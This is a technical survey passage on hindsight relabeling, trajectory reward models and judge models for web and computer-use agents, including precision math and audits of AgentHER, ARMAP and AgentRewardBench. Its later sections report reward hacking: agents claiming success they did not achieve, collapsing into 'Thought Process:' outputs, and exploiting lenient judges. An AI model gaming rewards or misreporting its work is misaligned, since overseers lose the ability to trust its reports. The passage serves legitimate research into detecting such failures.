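Ding gives a formal argument for why some invalid labels are acceptable. Let p now stand for the precision of the accepted pairs. Let G be the gain if all n accepted pairs were valid, so that each valid pair adds G/n, and suppose each invalid pair subtracts at most h/n. Then

expected gain ≥ p · G − (1 − p) · h.

With a precision of 0.971, the result is positive as long as h is less than about 33 times G. With a precision of 0.941, which AgentHER reached with a single model approving the labels, the limit is about 16 times G. By this calculation, relabeling is almost certain to help. The random-prompt experiment supports this for scattered errors, since nearly all of its pairs must have been invalid and the model still did slightly better than with successful runs alone.

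The bound assumes that the errors are independent and that the harm from each one has a fixed limit. Ding acknowledges both assumptions and calls the result a plausibility argument. But labeling errors share causes, such as a misleading page layout or a prompt that demands a complex task, so they are likely to occur together. A precision of 97.1 percent means that about 62 of AgentHER's 2,144 pairs are invalid. Suppose 50 of the invalid pairs come from runs that end on pages that look like confirmations, and only 30 valid pairs come from such runs. Precision within this group is then 37.5 percent, and the bound is positive for the group only if h is less than 0.6 times G.

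The harm from one invalid pair also depends on the other pairs. When most pairs are valid, a few invalid ones may not change what an agent does if it takes its most probable action. The pair that gives invalid pairs the majority can change what the agent does on every task of that kind, so it can do far more harm than a fixed share h/n of the total. Relabeling ten times as many runs would produce about 500 invalid pairs and 300 valid ones in this group, so most pairs would still be invalid.

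## How label errors enter trajectory reward models

Developers use trajectory reward models to choose which runs to train on, pick the best of several attempts, and reward an agent during reinforcement learning. Some prompt an existing model for a score, while others train a scoring model on relabeled runs. Preference training can also produce a reward indirectly, without a separate reward model. Labeling errors affect these three methods differently.

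### A score that never removes a run

OS-Genesis proposes a task from a single click and then has an agent attempt it, and some attempts fail. GPT-4o reads the task, the agent's reasoning and action at each step, and the last three screenshots. It gives the run a score R from 1 to 5 for completion and coherence. A 5 means the agent completed the task perfectly, with no noticeable redundancy. A 3 means partial completion, possibly ending in a loop or an error, and a 2 means the run left the path to the goal early or was very inefficient. The prompt also suggests a higher score for "valuable attempts" at complex tasks, even if the agent didn't finish.

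Training then draws run i with probability

P(i) = R_i / Σ_k R_k.

A run with a score of 2 therefore appears 40 percent as often as a run with a score of 5, and even a complete failure, with a score of 1, appears 20 percent as often. If half the runs score 5 and half score 2, the runs that score 2 supply about 29 percent of the training examples. If GPT-4o gives a failed run a 4 instead of a 2, the agent trains on that run twice as often.

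Sun and colleagues deliberately keep incomplete runs because these make up a large share of the data and often contain useful exploration. Their training has two parts, action training and planning training, and this argument is stronger for the first. In action training, the agent learns to choose an action from an instruction for a single step, such as "click the dropdown". A step from a failed run can teach this as well as any other step. In planning training, the agent learns to choose the next step from the task, so a wrong step in a failed run becomes an example of what to do.

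Sun and colleagues compared graded scores with using all runs equally and with keeping only complete runs. Keeping only complete runs helped slightly on tests that require planning but hurt performance on tests that give an instruction for every step. Graded scores worked better, most clearly on the planning tests. This supports keeping partial runs, which may contain many good steps before the first mistake. But keeping only complete runs also left less training data, so the comparison doesn't separate the value of the scores from the value of the extra runs.

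### What a rank correlation leaves out

To check GPT-4o's scores, Sun and colleagues had people rate a sample of 100 trajectories by the same guidelines. The Spearman correlation between the human and GPT-4o scores was 0.81 for phone trajectories and 0.80 for web trajectories. Spearman correlation compares only the order of the scores and equals 1 when both raters rank the trajectories identically.

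A scoring model can score runs too high without changing their order. Suppose people give four runs scores of 1, 2, 3 and 4, while the model gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The correlation is 1, but if runs are drawn for training in proportion to their scores, the worst run's share of the draws rises from 10 to 14 percent.

A high correlation can also hide a few very large errors. If a scorer ranks the three worst of 100 runs highest and orders the other 97 perfectly, the correlation is still about 0.83, slightly higher than the figures for OS-Genesis. If those three runs all end on pages that look like order confirmations, the scorer has a serious systematic error. Another kind of error is hidden when people and the model share guidelines, because if both follow an instruction to reward valuable attempts, they will agree.

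Some errors come from missing evidence. For the kettle run, the last three screenshots would show the product page, the same page scrolled down, and the returns policy. They wouldn't show the search results with the other kettles' prices, so only the record of the agent's steps could reveal that it never compared prices. In *OSReward*, Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026) later asked GPT-4o for yes-or-no verdicts on a different set of runs, and it judged 31 percent of the failed runs successful.

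### Training a reward model on invented failures

*ARMAP* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained a reward model instead of prompting an existing model for rewards. They argue that checking a run is easier than producing a good one, so a small model could learn to guide a larger agent. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, generated the training data in three stages.

The model proposes a task based on an observation of the environment, and an agent attempts it. Chen and colleagues describe this as random exploration, although the agent does have a task. The model then reads the run and writes a hindsight label, a refined task that the run is supposed to accomplish. For ScienceWorld, a text game about science experiments, Chen and colleagues prompt the model to elaborate the task "by adding more details", which makes unsupported claims more likely.

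Finally, the model changes some of the actions to create a run that should fail the refined task. Each training example consists of a task x, a positive run h⁺ and a negative run h⁻. The reward model R is VILA, a vision-language model with 3 billion parameters and an added layer that outputs a single number. Training minimizes

L = −log σ(R(x, h⁺) − R(x, h⁻)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns the difference in scores into a probability. The loss falls as the positive run's score rises above the negative run's.

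Chen and colleagues built 4,064 such pairs for ScienceWorld and 2,436 for WebShop, a simulated online shop. They used the trained reward model to choose between attempts and left the agent unchanged. With Llama-70B as the agent, the WebShop score rose from 50.4 to 62.0 when the reward model picked the best of up to ten attempts, and to 66.8 when it guided a tree search. On ScienceWorld tasks of the kind seen in training, picking the best attempt barely raised the same agent's score, from 57.2 to 57.3. The gains were larger for weaker agents, such as Microsoft's small Phi model, which went from 9.5 to 20.0 on those tasks.

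The small trained scorer also did better than a prompted Llama-70B. When the prompted model chose Phi's best attempt, the score was 16.0. The prompt may have encouraged leniency, since in one of its worked examples the task is to move a cup into a box, and a run whose final move failed still gets 0.75 out of 1.

### From a bad pair to a learned cue

One of the published ScienceWorld examples shows how errors in a pair can affect the reward. The task is to focus on a jug in the greenhouse and then move it to a green box in the kitchen. In the positive run, the agent goes to the greenhouse, focuses on the jug and stops without moving it. In the negative run, the agent goes to the greenhouse, connects a painting to the kitchen, and gets an error message when it tries to connect itself to a bathtub.

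To see what a model could learn from this pair, treat the reward as a weighted sum of features, R = Σ_k w_k φ_k. Write Δ for the score of the positive run minus the score of the negative run. A training step with learning rate η changes each weight by

η · σ(−Δ) · (φ_k(h⁺) − φ_k(h⁻)).

| Feature | Positive run | Negative run | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent focuses on the jug | yes | no | rises |
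| Environment returns an error message | no | yes | falls |
| Jug reaches the green box | no | no | none |

The task requires the jug to reach the box, but this pair doesn't train the model to reward that. The model learns to reward runs in which the agent focuses on the right object and avoids error messages. A neural network is more complicated than a weighted sum, but training also pushes it to use whatever differs between the two runs.

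An easily spotted negative also reduces what the model learns from later pairs. The factor σ(−Δ) is 0.5 at the start, when Δ is 0. Once error messages alone separate a pair by 4 points, the factor falls to 0.018 and the pair has almost no further influence. Thousands of such pairs would lower the training loss without teaching the model to check a task's final condition.

Some of ARMAP's negatives are more useful. In a WebShop example, the task is to buy 4-ohm, 6-watt speakers for under 50 dollars. In both runs, the agent buys 4-ohm speakers within the budget, but in the negative run it chooses a listing that offers only 10, 15 or 20 watts. This pair can teach the model to check the wattage but not the price, because both runs meet the price limit.

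Chen and colleagues found that the reward model's most common error was overlooking some of a task's conditions. In one case it accounted for price and size but missed a requirement about fluoride that appeared in the product description. We would expect this error from the weighted-sum example, though a 3-billion-parameter model may also have trouble processing long pages. Chen and colleagues recommend training data with more complex and detailed conditions.

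The quality of the labeling model had little effect. A Llama-8B agent guided by the reward model scored 35.7 on ScienceWorld when Llama-70B generated the training data and 34.7 when Phi did, compared with 29.9 without a reward model. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness. Alternatively, most of the benefit may come from coarse differences, such as invalid actions, which even a weak labeler can supply.

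The choice of loss mattered more. Chen and colleagues also trained the model to give every positive run a 1 and every negative run a 0. When this version chose the best of Llama-70B's attempts, the agent scored 47.2 on ScienceWorld, below the 57.2 it scored without a reward model. The pairwise loss may have done better because it removes the effect of features that both runs share, such as a difficult task or an unusual room. But it also ignores any condition that both runs fail.

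### Failures that agents really made

Later work relies less on invented failures. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) draws some of its training data from runs by 30 agents on 361 tasks in OSWorld, a test of desktop use in which scripts check the result. These runs include mistakes that agents actually make, and their labels don't depend on a language model's opinion of what counts as failure. *Guided by Trajectories* (2026) still builds positive and negative pairs from synthetic runs, some of which a model repaired. However, its tasks are questions with known answers, and it combines the learned reward with a reward for the outcome.

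The 2026 work by Sun and colleagues is closer to hindsight relabeling. It includes OS-Shepherd, a pair of reward models for computer-use agents. The researchers collected 321,631 verdicts from strong judge models on runs by many agents, and kept a run only when the verdicts were nearly unanimous. Models used the OS-Genesis method to write some of the tasks, including about a quarter of those for Ubuntu and Windows. The researchers then trained a model from Alibaba's Qwen3.5 family to reproduce the judges' reasoning and verdicts. A second stage used reinforcement learning on false successes, in which the agent declares that it has finished but has failed.

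After training, the smaller OS-Shepherd model caught 86.0 percent of failures on human-labeled runs, up from 59.9 percent, but it accepted only 86.6 percent of true successes, down from 98.9 percent. On a harder set, it caught 57.6 percent of failures, up from 14.1 percent. Training can therefore remove much of a model's leniency, even without new human labels. But an error that all the judges make can still pass the agreement test and become a training target.

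### A preference between two tasks

AgentHER creates a reward without training a separate reward model, because its preference data ranks each trajectory τ higher under the new task ĝ than under the original task g. Ding trains the policy π with

L = −w · log σ(Δ),

Δ = β log[π(τ | ĝ) / π_ref(τ | ĝ)] − β log[π(τ | g) / π_ref(τ | g)].

Here π_ref is the model before this training, and β is 0.1. Each part of Δ acts as a reward that is high when training has made the trajectory more probable for that part's task. Lowering the loss makes the trajectory more probable under the new task and less probable under the old one.

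This preference is sensible if the new label is valid and the run failed the old task. If the run failed both tasks, neither should be preferred, but the loss still favors the new one. If the run fits the old task better, the preference is backwards. A policy that correctly has Δ = −2 then gets a loss of 2.13 (before weighting), while one that wrongly has Δ = 2 gets 0.13.

The GitLab run shows this reversal at a single step. The original task's 30-day condition was a reason to filter the issues by date, but the new task gives no reason to do so. Because log π(τ | g) is a sum over the agent's steps, the loss makes filtering by date more probable when someone asks for every issue and less probable when someone asks for old ones.

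Even when the label is valid, the loss can penalize correct steps. It makes every step in the run less probable under the original task, including opening the list of issues, which was the right first step. The weight w does not protect against bad labels, because AgentHER sets it before the labeler writes anything. The GitLab run therefore keeps its weight of 0.82 despite the questionable label.

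### The term that does not cancel

The loss comes from direct preference optimization, which normally compares two responses to the same prompt. The method's derivation starts with a policy that earns as much reward r as possible while staying close to the reference model. For a task x, this ideal policy is

π*(τ | x) = π_ref(τ | x) · exp(r(x, τ)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities of all possible trajectories add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

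r(x, τ) = β log[π*(τ | x) / π_ref(τ | x)] + β log Z(x).

Developers can't compute Z(x), because it is a sum over every possible trajectory. In the standard method they don't need to. Both responses have the same prompt, so β log Z(x) disappears when one reward is subtracted from the other. In AgentHER the prompts differ, and the difference is

r(ĝ, τ) − r(g, τ) = Δ + β[log Z(ĝ) − log Z(g)].

AgentHER's loss leaves out the second term, β log Z(x). If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and the reference model succeeds at task x with probability s, then Z(x) = 1 − s + s·e^(1/β), so the omitted term is larger for easier tasks.

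In the extreme case, every run completes the new task and no run can complete the original. The first β log Z term is then 1 and the second is 0, so the omitted part accounts for the whole difference in reward. The ideal policy has Δ = 0, because no trajectory is better than any other at either task. But the loss treats Δ = 0 as no preference and pushes the policy away from this ideal. In a milder case, with success rates of 50 percent on the new task and 5 percent on the original, the omitted part is 0.23 and the ideal Δ is 0.77. Relabeling tends to replace a task that the agent failed with an easier one, so the omission is probably not a rare problem.

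Ding calls the weighted loss mathematically sound because the weights don't change which example is preferred. The claim about the weights is true, but it doesn't address the different prompts. The loss may still help teach the policy which task a trajectory belongs to. In Ding's experiments, adding the preference stage raised success on WebArena from 24.0 to 26.5 percent, or five more tasks out of 200. Ding didn't test a version that accounts for the missing term.

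### Optimizing against the score

The harm from a scoring error depends on how hard a developer optimizes against the score. Suppose 2 percent of an agent's attempts fail in a way that the reward model always ranks first. If the developer uses one random attempt, the chance of getting such a failure is 2 percent. If the developer uses the highest-scoring of 10 attempts, the chance is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 percent. With 100 attempts, it is about 87 percent. ARMAP allowed up to 10 attempts on WebShop and ScienceWorld and up to 100 on a number puzzle.

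Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. In the earlier shop example, the reward model scored failures on confirmation-like pages at 0.9 and successes on bare pages at 0.8. Suppose the agent starts out with 20 of these successes for every one of these failures. According to the formula for the ideal policy, training multiplies the ratio of failures to successes by e^(0.1/β), where a smaller β lets the policy move further from its starting point. With the same reward model, successes still outnumber failures by about 7 to 1 at β = 0.1, but failures outnumber successes by about 7 to 1 at β = 0.02.

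*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports this kind of failure in a robot task called Assemble-Nut. A vision-language model supplied the reward and often reported success before the task was complete. During training, the agent collected more and more of this reward but never completed the task.

Text models have learned even simpler exploits. In one study surveyed by Gupta and Joshi, a judge tended to approve answers that began like reasoning, and over 94 percent of the trained model's outputs came to consist only of "Thought Process:". In another, 5 of 10 training runs against a yes-or-no judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers. These outputs may have been rare or absent when the judges were first tested.

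A web agent's easiest exploit may be to claim success, since it can rewrite its account of a purchase much more easily than it can complete the purchase. In *OSReward*, Sun and colleagues hid the agent's thoughts and actions from the judges, and 22.7 percent of the verdicts changed. Changing the selection of screenshots or removing the click marker altered only 5 to 7 percent. *ZeroGUI* (2025) leaves the agent's responses out of the reward model's input to guard against such claims. Like the studies of text models, it found wrong acceptances more damaging than wrong rejections.

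A wrong verdict can also mislabel many individual actions. *SEAgent* (2025) labels every action in a run positive if its judge finds the run successful and free of redundant steps. If the judge finds a failure, only the actions before the first error are labeled positive, and the error is labeled negative. If a 20-step run first goes wrong at step 6, a correct verdict produces five positive actions and one negative one, while a mistaken verdict of success can make all 20 positive, including the error.

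Sun and colleagues estimate that a modest reinforcement learning run needs 51,200 verdicts, which at mid-2026 prices would cost about $4,000 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and $68 with the smaller OS-Shepherd model. This gives developers a strong reason to use a cheap scorer, but most of the cheap models in the study were more lenient.

### When imperfect rewards still help

An agent can improve despite a flawed reward. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of programming exercises whose tests accepted some wrong programs. Training on these tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on new problems changed by only 0.20. In an arithmetic experiment, the agent did not exploit a trigger that earned a false reward only half the time, because it offered too little advantage over answering correctly.

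Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained the agent UI-TARS on macOS, Windows and Linux. A small Qwen model supplied the reward after seeing only the task and the final screenshot. Even without error correction, this reward raised success by about 7.5 percentage points on average across three benchmarks. Correcting the reward added another 5.1 points. On OSWorld, for example, the corrected reward raised success from 28.3 to 43.2 percent.

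The correction uses error rates measured on a separate set of tasks. If the scorer rejects a share e₊ of successes and accepts a share e₋ of failures, the corrected reward is

r̂ = (r̃ − e₋) / (1 − e₊ − e₋),

where r̃ is the scorer's verdict, 1 or 0. With e₊ = 0.1 and e₋ = 0.2, an accepted run gets 1.14 and a rejected run gets −0.29. On average, successes then get 1 and failures get 0.

The best results came from a separate agent for each operating system. Within one system, the formula changes every verdict in the same way, so it can't change which runs score higher. The extra 5.1 points may come from the larger gap between the two rewards, which can act like a higher learning rate, or from the new penalty for rejected runs. The correction probably didn't remove a bias toward particular kinds of failure.

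For example, suppose the scorer accepts 90 percent of failures that end on a confirmation-like page, but only 20 percent of failures overall. The failures on that page then receive an average corrected reward of (0.9 − 0.2)/0.7 = 1, the same as a real success. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) proposes related corrections for mathematics, but its experiment with naturally occurring errors covers only correct answers that a checker rejected, whereas hindsight relabeling more often accepts failures. *GSAR* (2026) instead bases the reward for phone agents on interface elements that appear when a task has succeeded, and reports that the design of the reward critically affects the trained agent.

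Error rates can also change during training, which would make a correction based on the original agent out of date. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which a judge without reference answers caught 68 percent of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17 percent of a strong model's.

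## Filtering labels with a judge model

Most relabeling systems pass each trajectory and its label to a judge, a model that decides whether the trajectory carries out the labeled task, and train only on the pairs it accepts. Developers usually report the result as precision, the share of accepted pairs that are valid. High precision can mean that the judge is good at spotting bad labels or that the labeler wrote few of them.

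### How the base rate affects precision

The base rate π is the share of pairs that are valid before filtering. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of valid pairs it accepts, and its true negative rate (TNR) is the share of invalid pairs it rejects. Out of all the pairs, the judge accepts a share π · TPR that are valid and a share (1 − π) · (1 − TNR) that are invalid, so

precision = π · TPR / [π · TPR + (1 − π) · (1 − TNR)].

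The judge's own contribution is easier to see in the ratio of valid to invalid pairs:

ratio after filtering = ratio before filtering × TPR / (1 − TNR).

For example, a judge that accepts 90 percent of valid pairs and rejects 70 percent of invalid ones multiplies the ratio of valid to invalid labels by 0.9/0.3 = 3. If the labeler writes nine valid labels for every invalid one, the ratio rises to 27 to 1, and about 96 percent of the accepted labels are valid. If it writes one valid label for every three invalid ones, the ratio rises only to 1 to 1, and half the accepted labels are still invalid.

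### AgentHER with a single judge

Ding's audit of AgentHER provides enough data to assess the judge separately from the labeler. Three doctoral students read 200 WebArena pairs and decided by majority vote which were valid. In the single-judge version of AgentHER, the labeler also acts as the judge and accepts a label if its own confidence is high enough. It accepted 169 of the 200 pairs, and the students found 159 of those valid (94.1 percent). It rejected the other 31, of which the students found 12 valid (38.7 percent).

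| | Valid | Invalid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 159 | 10 | 169 |
| Rejected | 12 | 19 | 31 |
| Total | 171 | 29 | 200 |

The judge kept 159 of the 171 valid pairs (93 percent) and rejected 19 of the 29 invalid ones (about 66 percent). Approving every pair would have given a precision of 85.5 percent, so filtering added less than 9 points. That baseline agrees with Ding's separate finding that 15.0 percent of labels were invalid without a confidence filter.

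With the same two rates, precision would fall quickly for a labeler that made more mistakes.

| Valid before filtering | Precision after filtering |
|---|---|
| 85.5% | 94% |
| 70% | 86% |
| 50% | 73% |
| 30% | 54% |
| 10% | 23% |

If 30 percent of the pairs are valid, the judge would have to catch about 97.5 percent of the invalid ones, instead of 66 percent, to get back to 94 percent precision.

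AgentHER's base rate was probably high because its runs came from agents with specific tasks, and an earlier stage had dropped the least promising runs. Other pipelines start with lower base rates. GPT-4.1 rated only 47.4 percent of SynthAgent's runs without task rewriting as having completed their task. At that base rate, AgentHER's judge would have a precision of about 71 percent.

The audit is small, so these projections are rough. With 29 invalid pairs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true negative rate runs from about 47 to 80 percent, so at a 30 percent base rate the precision could be anywhere from 43 to 67 percent. The students may also have missed errors, since each spent about three hours on the 200 pairs, or 54 seconds per pair, and some errors only become apparent after comparing several pages. The audit's ToolBench half gives similar rates, about 93 and 61 percent,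 although its reported percentages don't all correspond to whole numbers of pairs.

### Using a judge's error rates elsewhere

A developer who knows a judge's two rates can estimate the base rate of a new dataset without having people check it. If the judge accepts a share A of the new pairs, then

π = (A + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

Epidemiologists have used this formula, the Rogan–Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from imperfect test results. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of judges for agents that handle customers' transactions, recommends using a judge's measured error rate to correct quality figures, rather than only reporting it beside them. If AgentHER's judge accepted 52 percent of a new set of pairs, the formula would give an estimate of 30 percent valid pairs overall, which would imply that about half the accepted pairs were invalid.

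According to the same study, accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is misleadingly high when one class is much larger than the other. AgentHER's judge was right on 178 of 200 pairs (89 percent), but approving every pair would have achieved 85.5 percent. The study also cites earlier measurements of judges with true negative rates below 25 percent.

Both the formula and the table of base rates assume that the judge's rates stay the same on new data. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues that these rates can depend on the trajectories the judge reads, so rates measured on one agent can't be assumed to hold for another. The paper recommends auditing a random sample of the new runs and, where the earlier audit doesn't cover them, reporting a range instead of a single corrected figure. Hindsight labels therefore need a new audit whenever the agent, the labeler or the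 websites change.

### Agreement bias

A true negative rate of 66 percent is fairly typical of judges from that period. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (Andrade, Cha and colleagues, 2025) tested judge models on about 1,300 agent runs. Most came from VisualWebArena, a set of web tasks that involve images, where the agent succeeded 47 percent of the time. The rest came from OSWorld, where the agent succeeded 22 percent of the time. The judges saw the screenshots and actions from the whole run and answered "success", "partial success" or "failure". Only "success" counted as approval. The researchers corrected errors in some of the benchmarks' own scripts, then compared the judges' answers with the scripts' results.

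Every judge accepted at least 80 percent of the successful runs. But Google's small Gemini 2.5 Lite rejected only 34 percent of the failed ones, GPT-4.1 64 percent, and GPT-5, the best of the group, 78 percent. Andrade and colleagues call this tendency to approve flawed behavior "agreement bias."

The precision formula implies that when failures are common, a judge can reject most of them and still have low precision. On OSWorld alone, GPT-5 accepted 90 percent of successes and rejected 86 percent of failures, for an accuracy of 87 percent. Since only 22 percent of the runs were successful, its precision was about 64 percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 97 percent of successes and rejected 63 percent of failures, which gives a precision of about 43 percent. More than half the runs in a training set filtered by this judge would be failures.

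Judges often wrote plausible reasons for their mistakes. In one example, an agent had to buy the cheapest product of a certain kind. It searched, opened the first result, put it in the cart and stopped, without comparing prices or checking out. The judge argued step by step that the run was a success. In another example, the judge approved an answer that nothing in the run supported. The same omissions make "Find the cheapest kettle with free returns" a bad label for the kettle run, so a judge with this bias would probably accept many unsupported goals.

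The bias was worse for weaker judges and for runs by stronger agents. It also appeared when the judge and agent came from different model families.

### Why more votes don't help

One remedy is to ask the judge several times and take the majority answer. Andrade and colleagues tried this with Gemini 2.5 Flash, sampling eight answers for each run.

| Method | TNR, VisualWebArena | TNR, OSWorld |
|---|---|---|
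| Verdict only | 44% | 60% |
| Written reasoning first | 47% | 63% |
| Written reasoning, majority of eight | 48% | 62% |
| Built-in thinking mode | 55% | 73% |
| Thinking mode, majority of eight | 55% | 71% |

Thinking helped, but voting made almost no difference. Voting makes the judge more likely to return its most common answer, so it only helps on runs where that answer is right. If the judge recognizes a certain failure 70 percent of the time, the majority of nine independent votes will be right about 90 percent of the time, but if it recognizes the failure only 30 percent of the time, the majority will be right about 10 percent of the time. Across the failed VisualWebArena runs, a single sampled answer agreed with the script 48 percent of the time on average, so losses from voting on some failures could easily cancel gains on others.

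The wording of the question mattered more than the number of votes. When Andrade and colleagues removed "partial success", leaving the judge two options, the true negative rate on VisualWebArena fell from 47 to 36 percent. The judge had apparently been using the middle option for runs that went well but missed part of the task. Hindsight labels often create the same mismatch by describing slightly more than the run achieved.

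### Writing down the requirements first

The judges often knew what a good run should look like. When Andrade and colleagues asked a model how someone would normally find the cheapest product, it gave sensible steps, but it didn't apply them once it had a finished run in front of it. Their remedy, self-grounded verification, therefore splits the judgment into two calls to the same model. For a task g, a first screenshot o₁ and a full trajectory τ, the model produces

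1. requirements k, sampled from P(k | g, o₁);
2. a verdict v, sampled from P(v | g, τ, k).

In the first call, the model describes how people typically accomplish such a task, without seeing what the agent did. In the second, it reads the run and its own description, then gives a verdict. For the label about the cheapest kettle, the description would probably include sorting by price or comparing several products. The kettle run contains neither, and having the description in writing makes that easier to detect. Asking for the description and the verdict in a single call worked less well, because the model tended to fit the description to the run it was judging.

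| Judge | TPR before | TPR after | TNR before | TNR after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Lite | 96% | 90% | 34% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 96% | 92% | 40% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 88% | 55% | 76% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 87% | 64% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 85% | 78% | 87% |

The true negative rate rose for all 14 judges tested, by up to 25 points, but most judges also rejected more of the successful runs. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile for a filter depends on the base rate. At Gemini 2.5 Flash's rates, if 855 of 1,000 pairs are valid, the proportion in AgentHER's audit, the two-call method removes about 30 more invalid pairs and loses about 51 more valid ones. If only 300 are valid, it removes 147 more invalid pairs and loses 18 more valid ones. A developer with a careful labeler may reasonably prefer the lenient judge, while one who labels aimless exploration almost certainly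 needs the strict one.

Some of the lost runs would have made poor training data. The benchmark scripts mostly check the final state, so if an agent is told to buy the cheapest item and simply buys the first search result, they accept the run when that item happens to be the cheapest. The two-call judge rejects the run because the agent never compared prices. This rejection counts as an error in the statistics, but it improves the training data, since an agent that imitates the run will usually buy the wrong item.

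Other rejections are mistakes by the judge. In one task, the user would accept an item from either Ohio or Pennsylvania, but the judge required the cheapest item across both states. The agent had already succeeded, but it ran out of steps trying to meet that requirement.

That case comes from an experiment in which the judge gave feedback while the agent was still working. The agent's success rate on VisualWebArena was 45 percent alone, 46 percent with the ordinary judge and 54 percent with the two-call judge. Wrong rejections did little harm. They affected 7.4 percent of the tasks, but the agent usually did some extra checking and still succeeded, and they caused failures in only 0.8 percent of the tasks. A filter for hindsight labels judges runs that have already finished, so the agent can't respond to a wrong rejection and the training set loses the run.

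Andrade and colleagues tested only tasks that existed before the run. A hindsight label may be harder to judge, because the labeler wrote it to match what the agent did. But the method seems well suited to catching invented purposes. If prompted to describe how people vet a seller, a model would probably list reviews, ratings and contact details, and the kettle agent looked at none of these. The method would not filter out trivial labels such as "Open a product page", because that label has only one requirement and the run meets it.

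### The AgentRewardBench baseline

Benchmark scripts are imperfect references, so *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025) used expert labels instead. Six researchers who work on web agents reviewed 1,302 runs by four agents on five benchmarks. On a subset that two of them labeled, they agreed about success 89.3 percent of the time. The study compared 12 model judges with the experts' verdicts and emphasized precision, because a false success in a filtered dataset becomes an example to imitate.

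The most precise judge, GPT-4o with a text version of the final page, had a precision of 69.8 percent and accepted 83.1 percent of the successful runs. The benchmarks' scripts had a higher precision, 83.8 percent, but accepted only 55.9 percent of the successful runs. For example, one script rejected a correct answer about a national park because the agent had written a full sentence instead of just the park's name.

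One of the judges was NNetNav's grader, running on a slightly newer Llama model. It had the lowest precision, 52.5 percent, and accepted 82.4 percent of the successful runs. On average, experts judged that the agents succeeded in roughly 38 percent of runs on WebArena, 29 percent on VisualWebArena and 15 percent on WorkArena++, a set of office tasks. If about 30 percent of all the runs succeeded, the grader's true negative rate was about 68 percent, close to that of AgentHER's judge. The difference between 52.5 and 94.1 percent precision would then come mainly from the base rates. NNetNav's labeler writes its tasks to fit the runs, so its base rate should be higher than 30 percent, but Murty and colleagues did not measure it. The grader's 52.5 percent precision therefore doesn't mean that nearly half of NNetNav's training data is invalid.

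Lù and colleagues also examined GPT-4o's errors as a judge, and several began with what the agent wrote about its own actions. One agent had to open the product in the second row and second column of a page. It opened the second product in the first row but wrote that it had found the right one, and the judge accepted this claim. Another agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter, then wrote that the filter was in place, and the judge repeated this in its reasoning.

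In other cases the judge overlooked part of the task. An agent told to buy a box of cereal stopped after adding it to the cart, and the judge wrote that the agent had purchased it. Giving the judge more to read didn't reliably help. GPT-4o Mini had a precision of 64.5 percent with the final screenshot and 62.1 percent when it also had the text version of the page.

### Judges from late 2026

The 2025 results come from models that developers have since replaced. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (Subramanian, November 2026) evaluated newer judges on 292 test runs from AgentRewardBench, 32 percent of which succeeded. The judges read the task, the agent's actions and shortened reasoning, and a text version of the final page, but saw no screenshots. Each judge gave a probability of success, and a probability above one half counted as acceptance.

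| Judge | Precision | TPR | TNR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.9% | 34.8% | 98% | 0.874 |
| GPT-5.6 without reasoning | 77.3% | 63.0% | 92% | 0.907 |
| GPT-5.6 with reasoning | 81.1% | 65.2% | 93% | 0.918 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with reasoning | 89.3% | 54.3% | 97% | 0.933 |
| Kev-4B | 65.3% | 88.0% | 79% | 0.887 |

The true negative rates can be calculated from the precision and true positive rates, which are consistent with 92 successful and 200 failed runs. AUROC is the chance that the judge gives a random successful run a higher probability than a random failed one, so it doesn't depend on where the developer sets the threshold. Kev-4B is a small "decision model", which outputs probabilities without writing text.

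Unlike the judges of 2025, which accepted too many failures, the four general-purpose models in the table accept few failures but reject between a third and two thirds of the successes. Better models are probably part of the reason. The test also differed in ways that could make judges stricter, since without screenshots a judge has less evidence that a run succeeded. The threshold matters too. Kev-4B looks lenient in the table, but when Subramanian raised its threshold until its precision matched that of GPT-5.6 with reasoning, it accepted only 29.3 percent of the successes.

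The newer judges keep fewer invalid pairs than AgentHER's single judge, but also fewer valid ones. If Opus 5.5's rates held on 1,000 pairs with AgentHER's base rate, it would keep about 465 valid pairs and 4 invalid ones, while AgentHER's single judge would keep about 795 valid pairs and 50 invalid ones. The lost valid pairs may not be a random sample, so relabeling more runs may not make up for them, even though each run costs only a fraction of a cent to relabel. A judge without screenshots is likely to reject successes that only an image can confirm, such as choosing a shirt by its pattern, and the agent would then see few examples of such tasks.

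At a base rate of 30 percent, Opus 5.5 would reach a precision of about 89 percent, compared with 54 percent for AgentHER's judge. This improvement makes noisy sources such as free exploration much more usable than they were in 2025.

### Confident endings

A judge that is accurate on average can still be bad at detecting a particular kind of failure. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) studies false successes, in which an agent announces that it has finished but hasn't. Five judge models tried to distinguish false successes from real ones on tau2-bench, a test in which agents serve simulated customers. Under various prompts, none had an AUROC above 0.65, where guessing would give 0.5. Claude Sonnet scored 0.640, and 0.632 when also given the full task specification, so missing information doesn't seem to have been the main difficulty.

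On AppWorld, where agents operate apps through code, the judges compared false successes with runs in which the agent admitted failure. Both kinds of run had failed, but the judges consistently rated the honest ones as worse failures. Even with a prompt explaining that an agent that only reads data cannot have completed a task that requires changing it, GPT-4o did barely better than chance (AUROC 0.537).

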